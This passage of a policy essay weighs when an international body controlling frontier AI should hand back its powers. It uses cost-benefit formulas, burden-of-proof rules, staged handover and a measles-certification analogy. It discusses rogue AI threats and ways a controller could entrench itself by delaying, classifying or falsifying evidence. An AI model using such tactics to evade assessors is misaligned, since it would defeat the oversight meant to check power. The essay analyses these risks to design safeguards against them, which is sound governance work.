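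Finke wants the members, rather than the new organization alone, to approve the conditions, because some governments worry about AI more than others and their disagreement should rule out terms that are too lax or too strict. The notice period is about as long as the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. It would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

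Finke's plan is for a limit on training, so applying it to a controller is an inference. One weakness is that extending control would require agreement, so a member that opposed continued control could reject every proposal and wait for it to end. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, but a controller's strongest supporters might dominate that group.

### Is another year of control worth it?

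Whoever votes on an extension has to compare two dangers. Let *r* be the amount by which another year of control would reduce the total chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and *K* the loss from such a catastrophe. Let *q* be the chance that the controller makes itself impossible to remove during that year, and *J* the loss if it does. Waiting is worthwhile only if

*rK* > *qJ*.

The formula leaves out the benefits of AI that people miss while they wait, which would count against waiting.

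Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, permanent rule by the controller would be a loss of 50, and the controller has a 1 percent chance of entrenching itself each year. The right side is then 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Handing over now would carry a 3 percent risk of catastrophe. Handing over in a year would carry a 2 percent risk, plus 0.2 percent for the year of waiting. Waiting therefore reduces the risk by 0.8 percentage points, so the left side is 0.008 × 100 = 0.8. This is greater than 0.5, so the controller should stay.

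A year later, handing over carries a 2 percent risk. Defenses are now improving more slowly, so waiting another year would reduce this only to 1.7 percent, and the wait itself would again add 0.2 percentage points. The left side is therefore 2 − 1.7 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the controller should hand over control. A 2 percent risk of catastrophe is still frightening, but another year of control would reduce it very little.

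Looking only one year ahead can be a mistake if an important defense takes longer to build. Suppose new vaccine factories will open in three years, and waiting for them would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. The chance of entrenchment over three years is about 3 percent, so the comparison is 2 against 1.5, and waiting three years is worthwhile even though waiting only one would not be.

Nobody knows the true value of *r*. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, most put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent, while 38 percent put it at 10 percent or more. None of these estimates is for a world that has spent years building defenses.

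The table keeps the losses of 100 and 50 and assumes that a year of waiting removes a tenth of the risk. The 1 percent row and the chances of entrenchment are invented.

| Risk of catastrophe after handover | 0.1 percent chance of entrenchment | 1 percent chance | 4 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Wait | Hand over | Hand over |
| 10 percent | Wait | Wait | Hand over |
| 25 percent | Wait | Wait | Wait |

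Someone who thought all nine cases equally likely could average each side, getting 1.2 for the left and 0.85 for the right, so she would wait. But if she halved only her highest estimate of the risk, the left side would fall to about 0.8 and she would hand over. The risk might also rise during the wait, since better algorithms make secret training easier every year. Then *r* would be negative, and waiting would be a mistake no matter how trustworthy the controller was.

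### Who has to prove what?

When test results are inconclusive, the handover decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that red teams have attacked hospitals 500 times without success. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could be anything up to about 0.6 percent, so the trials can't establish whether attackers succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. The controller then stays if supporters of handover have to prove that the world is safe, but leaves if it has to prove that the world is still in danger.

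People who mainly fear extinction will want the burden of proof to fall on supporters of handover, while people who mainly fear dictatorship will want it to fall on the controller. One compromise is to shift the burden over time. For the first few years, anyone who wants control to end would have to show that defenses are strong enough. After a set date, control would lapse unless the controller persuaded the members to renew it.

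Such a date differs from the deadline in MacAskill's draft treaty, which only requires members to make new arrangements. It also makes the voting rule very important. The council that governs the 2025 MIRI agreement would begin with two members, the United States and China. If both had to agree to renew control, either could end it by refusing. If control instead continued until both agreed to end it, either could prolong it. A larger body could require a larger majority at each renewal, for example 50 percent, then 60, then 75 (invented figures), making control harder to prolong.

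Finke warns that a single expiry date would give everyone who wants to influence the decision one date to target. Different powers could lapse on different dates, which would spread out the lobbying and leave AI developers with no single day to prepare for.

Findings of stability should expire too. If defenses can withstand attackers whose AI handles tasks *m* times as long as today's best AI can, and that length doubles every *d* months, the margin lasts for

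*d* × log₂ *m*

months. With an invented margin of four, it would last about 7 months at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, or 11 months at the slower rate for hacking tasks. If the assessment itself takes three months, the certificate is good for only four to eight months after it appears. A certificate for indoor air could last longer, because filters don't become less effective when someone releases a new model.

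### Returning powers in stages

Finke envisions raising the limit on training gradually, so that members can see how the world copes with each increase. The increases would have to be smaller than they otherwise could be, because more efficient algorithms also increase effective training. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a fixed limit allows about nine times as much effective training after two years. Raising the limit tenfold over the same period would make that about 90 times.

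Handing over one domain at a time, starting with cyber and leaving biology until last, works only for powers that concern a single domain, such as control over specialized biological tools. General-purpose models span domains, so a company that releases one to help programmers also releases any information about viruses it contains.

Starting with the steps that are easiest to undo may be better. This order is an inference, since nobody has published such a sequence.

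| Power returned | Could anyone reverse the step? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who may use models on companies' servers | Yes, by ordering the companies to cut off access |
| Training larger models | Partly, because new runs can stop but finished models remain |
| Publishing AI research | Hardly, because other researchers will already know the results |
| Publishing model weights | No, because people keep the copies they have downloaded |

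This order would make scientists wait while cloud companies regained their freedom, even though research restrictions are so intrusive that there is reason to lift them early. Stages could also let a controller return the powers it doesn't need and keep the one that matters, so each stage needs its own deadline.

### A certificate that countries can lose

Public health bodies already certify countries as having eliminated measles, and they can revoke that certification. In the Americas, an independent commission appointed by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the regional arm of the World Health Organization (WHO), makes the judgment. According to PAHO's *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, a country must show high vaccination coverage, at least 12 months without endemic transmission, good surveillance and an effective response to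 outbreaks. TechNet-21's *Laboratory support for the verification of elimination of measles and rubella* describes guidance, drawn from all WHO regions, that sets a minimum of 36 months since the last known endemic case.

A country can keep its measles elimination status even when travelers bring in the virus and cause outbreaks. It loses that status only when the same strain has spread without interruption for 12 months. Laboratories use genetic evidence to distinguish one long chain of infections from several short ones. Defensive stability is likewise compatible with contained attacks.

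A country can report no measles because it isn't looking for it, so PAHO (2025) sets a target of at least 80 percent on each of four measures: adequate investigation of cases, adequate blood samples, samples that reach the laboratory within five days, and results within four days. If the four were independent, a country that just met each target would still do everything properly in only 41 percent of cases. A certifier of defenses against rogue AI could similarly refuse to count a year without detected incidents toward the handover condition unless defenders had found most of the harmless test agents released that year.

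PAHO (2025) announced on November 10, 2025 that Canada had lost its measles elimination status. An outbreak that began in New Brunswick in October 2024 had spread across the country, with more than 5,000 confirmed cases, and the commission found that the virus had circulated for at least 12 months. The Americas as a whole lost their status too, because endemic transmission in one country is enough, and the same rule should apply to rogue AI.

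Regaining measles elimination status is slow. Brazil lost it in 2019 and regained it in 2024. The Public Health Agency of Canada published *Multi-jurisdictional Measles Outbreak is Over* (2026) in October 2026, but Canada still needs at least 12 months without transmission, according to Alberga's *Canada makes progress toward measles-free designation as U.S., Mexico status revoked* (2026). On November 17, the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their status as well, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

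The region once stopped checking too soon. Andrus recalls in *Sustaining measles and rubella elimination through the Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission* that PAHO disbanded its original commission after the commission verified elimination in 2016. Venezuela and Brazil then lost their elimination status, and PAHO had to create a new commission in 2019. Assessors of AI defenses should likewise stay in place after the controller leaves.

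Measles is an easier case than rogue AI because doctors know what it looks like, a vaccine exists, and the virus can't deliberately evade detection. A rule that waits for 12 months of continuous spread would be far too slow for AI. Vaccination coverage gives an earlier warning. In 2024, coverage with the second dose averaged 79 percent across the Americas, well below the 95 percent needed to prevent outbreaks. A certifier should withdraw a certificate when defenses fall below the required level, before anyone exploits the gap.

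### When the controller keeps the records

The most serious objection to the scheme is that a controller that gathers the evidence can postpone the handover. The controller could delay a report, ask for more research or classify the figures that would show it is no longer needed.

The measles review of the United States shows how easily a verdict can be delayed, even with an independent commission. PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) announced in January that the commission had invited both countries to a review on April 13, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US requests international health agency to delay measles review meeting* (2026) reports that American officials asked for a postponement to finish their analysis, including genetic sequencing. PAHO's *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026) announced that the review would move to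 November, citing that analysis and the commission's regular schedule.

The 12-month period for the United States had ended on January 20, so the country kept its status for about 300 days after the date that decided the case. PAHO points out that postponing the meeting does not change the date for applying the test. The delay may have been justified, because the verdict depended on whether the outbreaks formed a single chain. But a controller could always find one more analysis worth waiting for. It would also have much more to lose, since it would give up its power over AI, while Stobbe and Shastri (2026), in *Measles is no longer considered eliminated in the US and Mexico*, describe the loss of elimination status as largely symbolic.

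Using several assessors would make it harder for the controller to corrupt the assessment. Under the terms of reference from PAHO (2021), national committees submit reports and the regional commission then reaches its own conclusion. The 2025 MIRI agreement supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, which could also supply evidence on when to end the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that the controller has a 20 percent chance of corrupting any one assessor. Its chance of corrupting a majority is then about 10 percent with three independent assessors and 6 percent with five. But if all five rely on the controller's data, and it has a 20 percent chance of falsifying that data unnoticed, adding assessors cannot bring the risk below 20 percent. Each assessor therefore needs the right to collect its own evidence.

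Publishing the data would let universities and rival governments repeat the calculations. But some of the data, such as a list of hospitals with unpatched software, would help attackers. The assessors could publish totals immediately and the details after the software is patched, while giving inspectors from several countries the full records in confidence.

Outside judges would have less reason to favor the controller, but they can have interests of their own. Health Policy Watch's *US Measles Elimination Status Review Postponed for 'Technical Reasons', Says WHO* notes that PAHO was keen to keep the United States as a partner after the country left the WHO. This doesn't show that PAHO postponed the review for that reason, but it suggests that judges of a controller should have fixed terms and a budget that the controller can't cut.

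All of these replies need a deadline for the verdict. If the controller's figures are late, the assessors should decide on the evidence they have. PAHO's commission can also return a third verdict, "undetermined", which it gave four countries because they had too little data (PAHO, 2024). The handover condition has to specify what happens after such a verdict, or a controller could stay in power by keeping the evidence incomplete.

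### Taking control back

If defenses fail after handover, governments may want the controller to return. A power to resume control makes an early handover less dangerous, but it also gives anyone who wants control a reason to declare an emergency. Finke warns that someone who wants to keep AI restrictions could deliberately cause incidents, and a former controller could do the same to regain control.

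The treaties that Finke reviewed show the problem with letting states judge their own emergencies. North Korea cited hostile American policy when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other members still dispute whether it was entitled to leave. A body that would gain power from an AI emergency should therefore not be the one that declares it.

False alarms would be a problem even if everyone were honest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a real emergency occurs in 1 percent of years. A monitoring body recognizes 90 percent of these emergencies but raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years. About 85 percent of its alarms would then be false. If control could return only when two independent bodies of this kind both raised the alarm, about 23 percent of returns would be mistakes. However, this rule would miss 19 percent of real emergencies, compared with 10 percent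 for a single body.

Waiting for a second opinion could be disastrous if a rogue system is spreading quickly, so operators and police should be able to isolate suspicious machines immediately under ordinary law. Exceptional powers should still require a second opinion, and they should be narrow and brief. For example, a dangerous training run might justify closing certain data centers for a month, but not taking over every AI company.

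### A draft

A condition that combined these choices might read as follows. All the numbers are illustrations.

1. Control ends after five years unless two-thirds of the members vote to renew it. Each renewal lasts one year.
2. Sixty days before each vote, three assessors publish separate findings on whether the world is defensively stable. They collect their own data and include the results of a trial without the controller's systems.
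3. If two assessors find the world stable, handover begins and no renewal is possible.
4. If the assessors can't reach a finding, members may renew control twice. After that, control ends unless two assessors find that the world is unstable.
5. Powers return in stages, starting with those that are easiest to take back. Each stage has a deadline.
6. After handover, the assessors repeat their work every six months. A bad result obliges governments to repair the defenses, but does not bring the controller back.
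7. Control can resume only if two bodies outside the controller confirm an emergency. It covers only the powers they name and ends after 30 days unless they confirm the emergency again.

The fourth clause would be the hardest to negotiate. It could end control even though nobody had shown the world to be safe, which people who most fear extinction would find reckless. Without it, a controller could keep control for as long as the evidence remained unclear, and evidence about the rarest and worst catastrophes might never become clear.
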